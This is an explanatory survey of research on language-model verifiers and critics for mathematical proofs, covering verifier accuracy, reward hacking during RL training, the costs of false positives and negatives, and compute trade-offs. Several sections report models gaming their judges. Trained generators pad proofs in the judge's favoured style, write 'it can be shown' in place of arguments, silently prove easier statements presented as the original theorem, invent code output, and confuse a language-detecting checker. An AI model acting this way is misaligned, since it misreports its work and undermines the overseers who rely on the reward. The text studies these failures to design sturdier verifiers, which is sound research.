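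Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, identified two common ways verifiers come to accept flawed olympiad proofs. A verifier may repeat the faulty reasoning and endorse it, or it may supply a missing argument itself and accept the proof as if the argument had been there. One of their prompts makes use of the second tendency by telling the verifier to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. One that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

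*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grading 48 solutions from 0 to 7. People had made these solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The paper measures agreement with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more. Two human graders agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, as when a critic reads a proof of a new problem, the best score was 0.53. The test covers only six problems, and inserted errors may differ from the ones models make.

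### What a reward for verdicts teaches

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), mostly at NVIDIA, investigated whether training on verdicts improves a verifier's mathematics. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on human-graded proofs. The reward depended only on whether the model's verdict matched the human one. They tested it on 204 contest proofs and on solutions to 19 hard short-answer problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers.

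In the table, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts. For the short-answer problems, "correct" refers only to the final answer.

| Verifier | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, answers | Recall, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Standard prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
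| Strict prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs but did not measurably change precision on final answers. The untrained verifier accepted about 67 of every 100 solutions with right answers and 44 of every 100 with wrong ones, while the trained one accepted 17 and 10. It had become much stricter but hardly better at telling the two groups apart. A strict prompt had almost the same effect without training. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to detect features such as missing justifications more than mathematical errors.

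The fall in recall isn't necessarily a fault, because a strict verifier may be right to reject a correct answer if the reasoning has gaps. But accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake, and more than a third of the solutions that the trained verifier accepted had wrong answers.

A grader can also score well on proof benchmarks by using superficial cues. On a human-graded test set, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any proof if the problem mentions a triangle, accepts other proofs that contain a line of three hyphens, and rejects the rest. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often failed at geometry, and some of the stronger generators used hyphens to separate sections.

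High accuracy can also hide a verifier's failure when correct proofs are rare. In another test by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. It rejected 41, for an accuracy of 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix the problem.

Yang and colleagues found that rewarding only verdicts can also reinforce repetitive or broken text that happens to end in the correct verdict. They added a second model that detects such text and cancels its reward. It flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one sampled stretch of training. This filter prevents training from collapsing, but it doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent critique that invents an error would still pass.

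Yang and colleagues assembled 20,904 labelled proofs for training, using human-written solutions and model-written proofs on which five model verdicts agreed. People checked samples of the model-written proofs. The 32-billion-parameter verifier was right on 82.4% of a human-labelled test set, up from 72.5% before training. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8% overall but rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs. It did worst on proofs that relied on made-up results.

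Rewarding a verifier's explanations as well as its verdicts seems to help, though the direct evidence for proofs is limited. Kong and colleagues trained two verifiers from the same 35-billion-parameter model, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other also for how well its explanations matched the experts' notes. The verdict-only verifier rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and the other rejected 72.1%, with almost no difference on valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gap is at most four or five proofs.

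Additional labelled data and a stricter acceptance rule contributed more. The final system accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. Its balanced score for verdicts was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar benefit outside mathematics, in models that choose the better of two responses. They multiplied a reward for the choice by a reward for matching the reasons human judges gave. The model reproduced 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% when only the choice was rewarded.

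### Finding an error and checking one

Meta-verification assumes that checking a named error is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. They measured the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether a proposed error invalidated the proof. The two tasks use different items, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they support the assumption.

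Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. The first searches for errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller pieces of it. The second classifies each proposed error as a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial error. Each proposed error has a probability of being substantial, and the proof's rejection score is the highest of these, because one substantial error is enough to reject a proof.

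Nie and colleagues compared methods at cutoffs that rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs. On the research-level set, voting among repeated verdicts rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs, OSVerify rejected 58.0%, and OSVerify with a specially trained second part rejected 62.3%. They chose the cutoffs using the test labels, so a user without labels would probably do somewhat worse. The system also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which suggests that critics can now help research mathematicians. But in the controlled test, even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid proofs.

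### Formal checking in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts one only if it establishes the stated theorem. The kernel doesn't report false errors or miss gaps, so it needs no meta-verifier. Systems that write formal proofs can still solve very hard problems. Shao and colleagues note that one such system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025.

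However, the problem and its proof are usually written in ordinary language. A translation into Lean can omit a condition, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, and Lean will then correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) measured how often this happens with a small prover. Of the MATH-500 statements that contained the correct answer and were proved, 9.6% did not match the original problem. For AIME 2025 the figure was 87.5%, apparently seven statements out of eight. The prover could rarely prove faithful versions of such hard problems, so most of its successes came from faulty translations that happened to be easier. Better translation would reduce these mismatches.

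Checking the translation into Lean means relying on a language-model judge again. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model judged whether Lean statements matched their informal versions and was right 84.5% of the time. But of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful, only 40 were.

Checking an informal proof requires translating its steps as well as the theorem, because Lean might confirm that a implies c even though the proof's route through b is invalid. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a proof into small inferences and translates the suspicious ones separately. A language model scores how faithful each translation is, and only faithful ones go to Lean, where the system tries to prove the claim or its negation. If it can prove neither, the result is inconclusive, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

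GPT-5.4 alone correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognised that there was none, in 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs. FaithSieve raised this to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the test of faithfulness, which let in formal evidence about the wrong statement, accuracy fell to 70.9%, below that of GPT-5.4 alone.

Systems based on Lean can also be too strict. *LeanSide* (2026) evaluated one on 137 proofs from user studies, of which 56 were fully correct. The system rarely passed a flawed proof, but it marked 11 of the correct ones as wrong and 4 as incomplete. By contrast, the more lenient models in *AdvancedMathBench* accepted nearly every valid proof but also most flawed ones.

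Lean and a critic also help with repair in different ways, although none of these studies compares them as guides to revision. When a formal proof is unfinished, Lean displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. For the repunit proof, the remaining goal would be to show that every polynomial with the required property belongs to the stated family. This describes the gap exactly but doesn't suggest how to close it. A critic could suggest comparing the polynomial's values at very large repunits with its leading term, which does lead to a proof, but it could just as fluently recommend a method that fails.

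## When the generator learns to please its critic

Researchers measure a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions. In training, the same verifier judges whatever the generator currently writes, and each update makes the solutions the verifier accepted more likely, including the wrong ones. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, can therefore rise even though the verifier doesn't change.

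Suppose that 95 of every 100 wrong solutions to Tim's problem leave out Netflix and the other five misread "each". A verifier that rejects every omission but accepts every misreading has a false positive rate of only 5%. But in a GRPO group with seven omissions and one misreading, the misreading gets an advantage of 0.875 and each omission gets −0.125. If repeated updates raise the misreadings to 60 of every 100 wrong solutions, the false positive rate becomes 60%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises during training but the quality it is meant to measure does not. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples has a similar cause, although their generator stayed the same.

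A more accurate verifier can make a worse reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of programs that check final answers. Language-model checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset, but they were easier to exploit, and the generators trained with them ended up worse.

### A frozen judge and a changing generator

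In October 2026, Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* followed this process on GSM8K. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions. At temperature zero they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges were other language models, which stayed frozen. Each judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word.

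Training used GRPO with eight solutions per problem. A control used the same recipe but rewarded correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0. The table compares each generator before training and after 150 steps, averaged over two to four runs. "Accepted" is the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted.

| Source of the reward | 0.5B accuracy | 0.5B accepted | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B accepted |
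|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | not run | not run |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | not run | not run |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | not run | not run |
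| Correct answers (control) | 33% → 32% | none | 61% → 65% | none |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller generator's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. These figures imply that at least 66% of all answers were wrong but accepted by the end, compared with at least 24% at the start.

Even in the control, which used perfect rewards, this short recipe improved the generators only a little. On a larger set of 500 problems, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's accuracy by 5.4 points and the smaller generator's by 2.2 points, a gain that could be chance. The larger generator's failure to improve with the judges' rewards and the clear falls in accuracy can therefore be attributed to the judges, but the smaller generator's failure to improve cannot.

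Accuracy on the training problems would have been misleading. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller generator's accuracy on these problems rose from 24% to 39% by step 40 before falling. Wang traced most of this rise to sampling. Training had made the generator more likely to produce the answer that was already its most probable, so its random samples improved while its answers at temperature zero did not. The same happened early in the control runs.

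Within each family of models, the larger judge remained more reliable. Wang set each judge's cutoff to accept 80% of correct solutions before training. The false positive rate on the smaller generator's solutions then rose from 45% to 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 27% to 86% for the 3-billion one and from 16% to 47% for the 7-billion one. Across families, size was a poor guide to reliability. Under the same procedure, the rate reached 76% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 89% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge, although the two had been almost equally good at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones before training.

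A judge much larger than the generator can still be hacked. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the smaller generator, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger generator. Yet the first pair reached Wang's main threshold for hacking 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings of judge and generator, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its lead over the generator.

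The accepted wrong solutions were fluent and contained ordinary errors, either a wrong setup or a slip in arithmetic. Wang found no strange strings of characters or other tricks in them. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly found 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct total is 41, but the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82.

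### Would a written critique have helped?

These judges answered in one word, without writing a critique. A verifier that redid the last sum in Randy's problem would probably have rejected the solution. Writing out an analysis greatly improved error detection in the *GenPRM* experiments, so critics should start with fewer false positives than one-word judges.

However, even the best judge in the experiment saw its false positive rate rise from 16% to about 50%. Wang also cites *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which studied tasks without checkable answers. Judges that didn't reason were easy to hack. Generators trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge, but partly by writing adversarial outputs. A judge's reasoning may therefore leave a generator with fewer errors to exploit, but make the remaining ones harder for researchers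 to notice.

The experiment was also limited to one easy benchmark and generators of at most 1.5 billion parameters. It omitted the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, and that penalty might have slowed the drift. The experiment shows that judges that give one-word verdicts without a reference answer are a dangerous source of rewards, but it leaves open how quickly a generator would exploit a good critic.

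### Longer proofs in a familiar template

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem with a larger model and a judge that marked whole proofs. Its June 2026 post *MaxProof* reports that the company had trained its M2 model on proofs with a single language-model judge and a marking scheme. Training scores kept improving, so the team later rescored the proofs with an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the training judge scored at least 0.7 but the independent scorer scored at most 0.3 had risen from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

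The proofs had also changed in appearance:

- Their visible length grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters.
- Numbered step headings and "Verification" sections came to appear in 70% to 80% of them.
- Openings such as "To prove" fell from about 80% of proofs to 10%, while "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.
- At difficult points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of an argument.

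MiniMax concluded that the model had learned the surface style its judge preferred and had not become better at mathematics. The increase in false positives supports the first claim, but the second is harder to check because the post doesn't report how many proofs were correct before and after. A longer proof can also be more complete, and a new opening phrase does no harm. The 8.0% figure also depends on the independent scorer, which may make mistakes.

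The explanation fits the evidence from Mahdavi and colleagues that proof judges often reward style more than valid mathematics. A generator trained with such a judge can raise its reward more by adding headings and routine detail than by closing a gap in the proof.

The changes were gradual, so a single test of the judge before training would have missed them. MiniMax now monitors nine signals during training, including length, repeated templates, vague phrases and the difference between training and evaluation scores.

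### A correct proof of a different problem

A generator can also satisfy a verifier with a valid proof of an easier statement. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models tested on research problems sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. In the repunit problem, for example, a proof might assume without saying so that the polynomials have integer coefficients. A critic that checks only whether each step follows from the last would find no error.

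An and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. However, their system doesn't train the models, so the behavior can't have come from training against its verifier. It may come from earlier training, or the models may simply misstate hard problems.

As a defence, QED first compares the statement in the proof with the original word by word, then checks the steps in a separate stage. With GPT-5.5 writing and checking the proofs, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is encouraging, especially because An and colleagues had found in early attempts that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call. But the sample is small. If 16% of accepted proofs were wrong, 17 acceptances would still all be correct about 5% of the time.

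### Four layers between the proof and the reward

For its next model, M3, MiniMax chose a verifier that rarely accepts wrong proofs, even if it rejects more correct ones. External frontier models did the judging, because the company's own models weren't yet reliable enough. Each proof passes through four layers:

1. Rules written in code give zero to clearly abnormal outputs, such as excessively long solutions, and skip the remaining layers.
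2. A language model rewrites the proof in a standard format.
3. Three differently configured judges score the proof from 0 to 1. They draw on two models and two modes, one with a marking scheme and one in which the judge has to find errors without it.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Most of the layers address a problem that occurred with M2. The length limit curbs padding, and the standard format removes the headings and openings that the old judge had favoured. Judging without the marking scheme reduces the benefit of mentioning its keywords, and using a second model reduces the benefit of matching the first model's preferences. The rewriting step introduces a risk, because a model that tidies a proof might also correct its errors.

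Graded scores let small errors in judging look like real differences, so MiniMax discards any group whose scores are too close together.

MiniMax doesn't report training runs with individual layers removed, so it isn't possible to tell which of them did most of the work.

### What the lowest score buys

Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones, and a proof passes only if all three accept it. If the judges err independently,

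wrong proofs that pass = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

correct proofs that pass = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 73%

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof raises the share of correct proofs rejected from 10% to 27%, but it cuts the false positive rate from 20% to 0.8%. If 100 of a generator's 1,000 proofs are correct, one judge accepts 90 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so only a third of the rewarded proofs are correct. The three judges together accept about 73 correct proofs and 7 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewarded proofs are correct.

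If the judges' errors coincide completely, all three accept the same 20% of wrong proofs and the same 90% of correct ones, so the extra judges change nothing. Real judges fall between this case and full independence. Suppose that 10% of wrong proofs contain an error that every judge misses, and that the judges err independently on the rest, with each still accepting 20% of wrong proofs overall. All three then accept about 10% of wrong proofs, more than twelve times the rate for independent judges. Almost all the wrong proofs that pass contain an error that every judge misses.

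Training makes this worse because it rewards those wrong proofs. Even if the judges' errors are nearly independent at the start, the generator will move towards the ones they share. Wang's experiment suggests that judges from different families do share some errors. Wrong solutions from generators trained with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges also partly fooled a Llama judge that was not used in their training, while those from training with the smallest Qwen judge hardly did. MaxProof has three judges but only two models, so at least two of the judges must use the same model, and their errors probably overlap more than those of unrelated judges.

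### A critic that has to name the error

MiniMax also trained M3 as a critic. It writes an analysis of the proof, lists the errors, and gives one of four verdicts, from no errors to fundamentally wrong. The training targets are the verdicts and error descriptions that the four-layer verifier had settled on, and the reward is

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_error measures how well the listed errors match the target errors, and R_verdict measures whether the verdict matches. If the critic correctly marks the repunit proof as flawed but lists an error that isn't there, it earns at most 0.3, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's multiplied reward would be zero. But the summed reward gives partial credit to a critic that finds the real error and misjudges how serious it is. Both parts of the reward depend on the target analyses, so the critic will learn any mistakes the original judges share.

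The finished M3 model writes, checks and repairs proofs. In the MaxProof search, it typically writes 32 proofs of a problem and checks each four times. It then revises the best ones for up to ten rounds, either by fixing the errors the critic found or by rewriting the proof with a different approach. The search stops early only when at least two proofs pass every check, because a single perfect score may be a false positive. It then picks the final proof through a series of pairwise comparisons. MiniMax reports that some of its largest gains came from instructing the critic to separate what the proof states from what the critic had added itself.

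Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the paper on *MaxProof*, report the scores with search. The scores without it come from Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*, an AI-written summary of that paper:

| Contest | One attempt | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 of 42 | 36 of 42 |

Each problem is worth seven points, so search added slightly more than the value of one problem in each contest. Both final scores are above the threshold for a human gold medal. According to HyperAI's summary of *MaxProof*, the system got no points on the hardest IMO problem, and on one USAMO problem it had found a better proof than the one it submitted.

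These scores are only indirect evidence that the cautious verifier prevented reward hacking, because the comparison measures the effect of search on a model that had already been trained. Language models may also have graded the proofs. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, which lists M3's score of 36, describes a procedure in which two strong judge models grade each proof and the lower grade counts. This procedure also takes the minimum over judges, so it has the same weakness if the judges make the same errors.

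### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

MiniMax puts avoiding false positives first. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on GSM8K, finding false negatives more harmful and estimating that a moderate rate of false positives helps. The researchers flipped correct verdicts at random with fixed probabilities, so the generator could not learn which wrong solutions would earn a reward. This may explain the difference.

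Theory gives no reason to expect random false negatives to be worse. A correct solution earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group average, so what matters is the difference:

learning signal = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a critic accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct solutions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap between them is the training signal, here 70% of its full strength. Each percentage point of either error weakens the signal by the same amount. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calculates the signal this way for random errors, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops the underlying theory. According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues' summary of that theory, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, provided the signal stays positive.

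In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), flipping 10% of verdicts at random had no measurable effect on GRPO training but removed 43% of the gain from using the same verifier to select solutions. Random errors matter less in training because it averages over thousands of verdicts, while selection depends on a few verdicts about one problem.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested every combination of six false positive rates and six false negative rates, from 0% to 50%. They ran each setting once, using Qwen2.5 generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and three group sizes, then fitted an equation to the resulting accuracies. For the larger generator, the fitted accuracy is highest with no false negatives and 30% false positives.

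However, the same equation gives little support for a difference between the two kinds of error. Starting from a perfect verifier, it predicts a gain of 8.5 points from adding 30% false positives alone and 7.8 points from adding 30% false negatives alone. Gains that large are hard to believe, so the curve probably fits poorly near zero error. For the smaller generator, the equation for final accuracy instead predicts a loss of 6.1 points from 30% false positives and 2.1 from 30% false negatives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues themselves advise caution about the supposed optimum.

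Another experiment with random errors found that false positives did more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks and three runs. Accuracy was 48.4% with exact rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. False negatives are therefore not always more harmful when errors are random.

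The generator's success rate may explain part of the variation. If 10% of 1,000 solutions are correct, a 10% false positive rate corrupts 90 rewards and a 10% false negative rate corrupts 10. If 60% are correct, the same error rates corrupt 40 and 60 rewards, respectively. The fits on GSM8K match this pattern, since false positives did more damage to the weaker generator. If this explanation is right, false positives matter more on hard problems, such as olympiad proofs, even when no generator can exploit them.

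### When the errors follow a pattern

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that studies that flip verdicts at random don't reflect how real verifiers err, because a rule-based checker gives the same wrong verdict every time it checks the same answer. A generator can learn from such a pattern.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program could also record the true accuracy. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result, and systematic false negatives had much the same effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the generators learned to avoid the mark. When it rejected every answer in English, one generator switched to Chinese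 and the other learned to confuse the program that detected the language.

Systematic false positives did more damage:

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| Those close to the correct number | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
| Those containing the word "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
| Those containing the word "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

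The two words had different effects because only "python" came with a worse way of solving problems. A generator could write "Certainly" and still solve the problem properly, so the word did no direct harm. But once every solution contained it, every reward was the same and GRPO had no signal to learn from. Generators that wrote "python" also began to write code and invent its output, and the reward reinforced this behavior.

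Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number initially produced fewer false positives than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the generator to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

This supports MiniMax's focus on errors that a generator can learn to produce. A systematic false positive lets the generator earn reward in a way that may be easier than solving the problem, while a systematic false negative usually leaves it other ways to earn reward. False negatives can still stop learning altogether if the critic rejects every correct solution to some kind of problem. They can also affect the style of proofs. Engineer's Codex notes that MaxProof's reward pushes the model towards defensive, exhaustive proofs, as one would expect if cautious judges reject short ones.

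Evidence from outside mathematics supports the same conclusion. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can determine exactly which reasons matter. When trained with a flawed verifier that didn't penalise irrelevant reasons, the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed verifier gave it 0.940. Verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly, for the same amount of misranking. In a second set of runs the ratio was 3.2, but with a range from 1.0 to 10.5, so its size is very uncertain.

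Two other results from that study limit the conclusion. Frequent random errors also did serious harm, leaving a true score of 0.641 after the same number of steps, though longer training might have recovered some of the loss. A language-model judge that ranked explanations almost correctly did no measurable harm; its run ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for exact rewards.

Occasional exact rewards can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Where accuracy had merely stopped improving, one exact step in ten mostly fixed the problem. The generator still produced what the flawed verifier rewarded, but it learned to combine this with correct arithmetic. With "python", one exact step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required an exact reward on every second step.

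## The cost of a second model, and whether one can do both jobs

Each proof that passes MaxProof's first filter needs four calls to language models before it earns a reward, one to rewrite the proof and three to judge it. The complaint that a second model is expensive covers four different costs:

- The critic's weights take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common setting, a critic with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, and training it takes several times more.
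- The critic uses tokens, both to read each solution and to write about it.
- The critic can't start until the generator finishes, and the generator can't revise until the critic finishes, so the user waits longer.
- In ordinary GRPO, the update has to wait until the critic has judged every solution in the group. A critic that writes as much as the generator doubles the amount of text the models write at each step.

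Using one model for both jobs saves memory. It doesn't save tokens or time, because the model still has to write the critiques.

### Counting the tokens

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out how many plain solutions a system could write for the price of its verifications. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution has T tokens and a verification has λ times as many, then S solutions with V verifications each take 2PT × S(1 + λV) operations. Dividing by 2PT, the cost of one solution, gives

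C = S(1 + λV)

A system that writes 4 solutions and verifies each 32 times, with verifications twice as long as solutions, uses as much compute as a majority vote among 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 solutions. One round of refinement uses as much compute as 2 + λ solutions, because the system writes a solution, a critique λ times as long, and a revision. If all three are equally long, the fair comparison is a vote among three solutions.

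The formula leaves out the compute used for reading and assumes that the generator and verifier are the same size. In these experiments they were the same model or two versions of it, so having a second model isn't the reason verification takes so much compute.

Singhi and colleagues compared self-consistency with best-of-N, scoring each solution by the average of several written verifications. When they counted only solutions, the verifier looked efficient. With 32 verifications of each solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions. Counting the verifications reversed the result:

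| Model | Test | Compute to match the vote | Compute to beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

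The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a gain of 2.5% is less than one problem on average. But voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so using 128 times as much compute to generate more solutions would not have helped. Verification is a poor use of a small amount of compute, but it can still help once voting stops improving.

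The trained Llama verifier also helped most where the generator was weakest, raising accuracy on the hardest level of MATH by up to 30% relative to the vote. It needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as the same model with only a prompt.

A system that uses a verifier has to split its budget, C, between solutions and verifications. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution to C^0.39. With a budget 16 times larger, the best split has about 4.9 times as many solutions and 2.9 times as many verifications per solution. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than verifications, meaning the ratio of the two exponents. For Qwen2.5-7B, that ratio was about 2.3.

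### A 2026 test with reasoning models

QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in that comparison, also needed the smallest multiples. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test with newer reasoning models. The system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language-model judges check each step, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. Qwen3-14B solved the problems and judged the steps, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote the solutions.

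On 100 science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, the system certified 35% of its attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. The researchers compared this with a vote among eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens and answered only when enough of them agreed. The vote also answered 35% of the questions and was right on 82.9% of those. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better. A vote among 30 solutions answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those. It used 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier, counting both input and output.

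There was no such comparison for mathematics, because votes are harder to count when equivalent answers take different forms. On AIME 2025, the system certified only 19 of its 90 attempts, and 94.7% of those were right.

Some of the compute also went to rewriting solutions rather than judging them. In a diagnostic run with a different setup, 52 of 88 completed problems failed during rewriting, before reaching any judge. A critic that reads the solution as the generator wrote it would not need this step. The system wrote as many tokens per problem as about 8.5 ordinary solutions, and counting the tokens it read raises this to about 19.

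### Waiting for the critic

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured waiting time on a single H100 processor. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved AIME 2025 problems. Two verifiers then checked its solutions, a discriminative one with 1.5 billion parameters and Heimdall, which writes out its reasoning. The table gives the average time per problem in seconds:

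| Solutions | Writing them | Scoring each with the small verifier | Checking each twice with Heimdall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |

Generating four solutions takes hardly longer than generating one because they can be generated in parallel. Heimdall's two checks can also run in parallel, but only after the solution is written, so checking a single solution triples the wait, from 273 to 825 seconds.

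With enough hardware to generate many solutions in parallel, voting among them takes about as long as generating the slowest one. Refinement calls still have to run in sequence because each depends on the one before. In *Refining Over Resampling*, for example, each solution went through 13 successive calls.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Researchers who recommend a separate critic can mean different things:

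- Separate weights: the critic is a different network from the generator.
- A separately trained role: the critic has had training in judging solutions, whether or not it shares the generator's weights.
- A separate context: the judgment comes from a new call to a model, not from a continuation of the response that contains the solution.

Three systems show how these can come apart. RL^V trains one model to solve and judge. TANGO, which the *STRIDE* experiments used for comparison, trains two models together. Danus, a system for research mathematics, gives one model two roles in different contexts. The table sorts these and some earlier systems:

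| System | Separate weights | Trained to judge | Separate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues' verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critique-RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TANGO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haosen Wang's frozen judges | Yes | No | Yes |
| RL^V | No | Yes | Yes |
| MaxProof with M3 | No | Yes | Yes |
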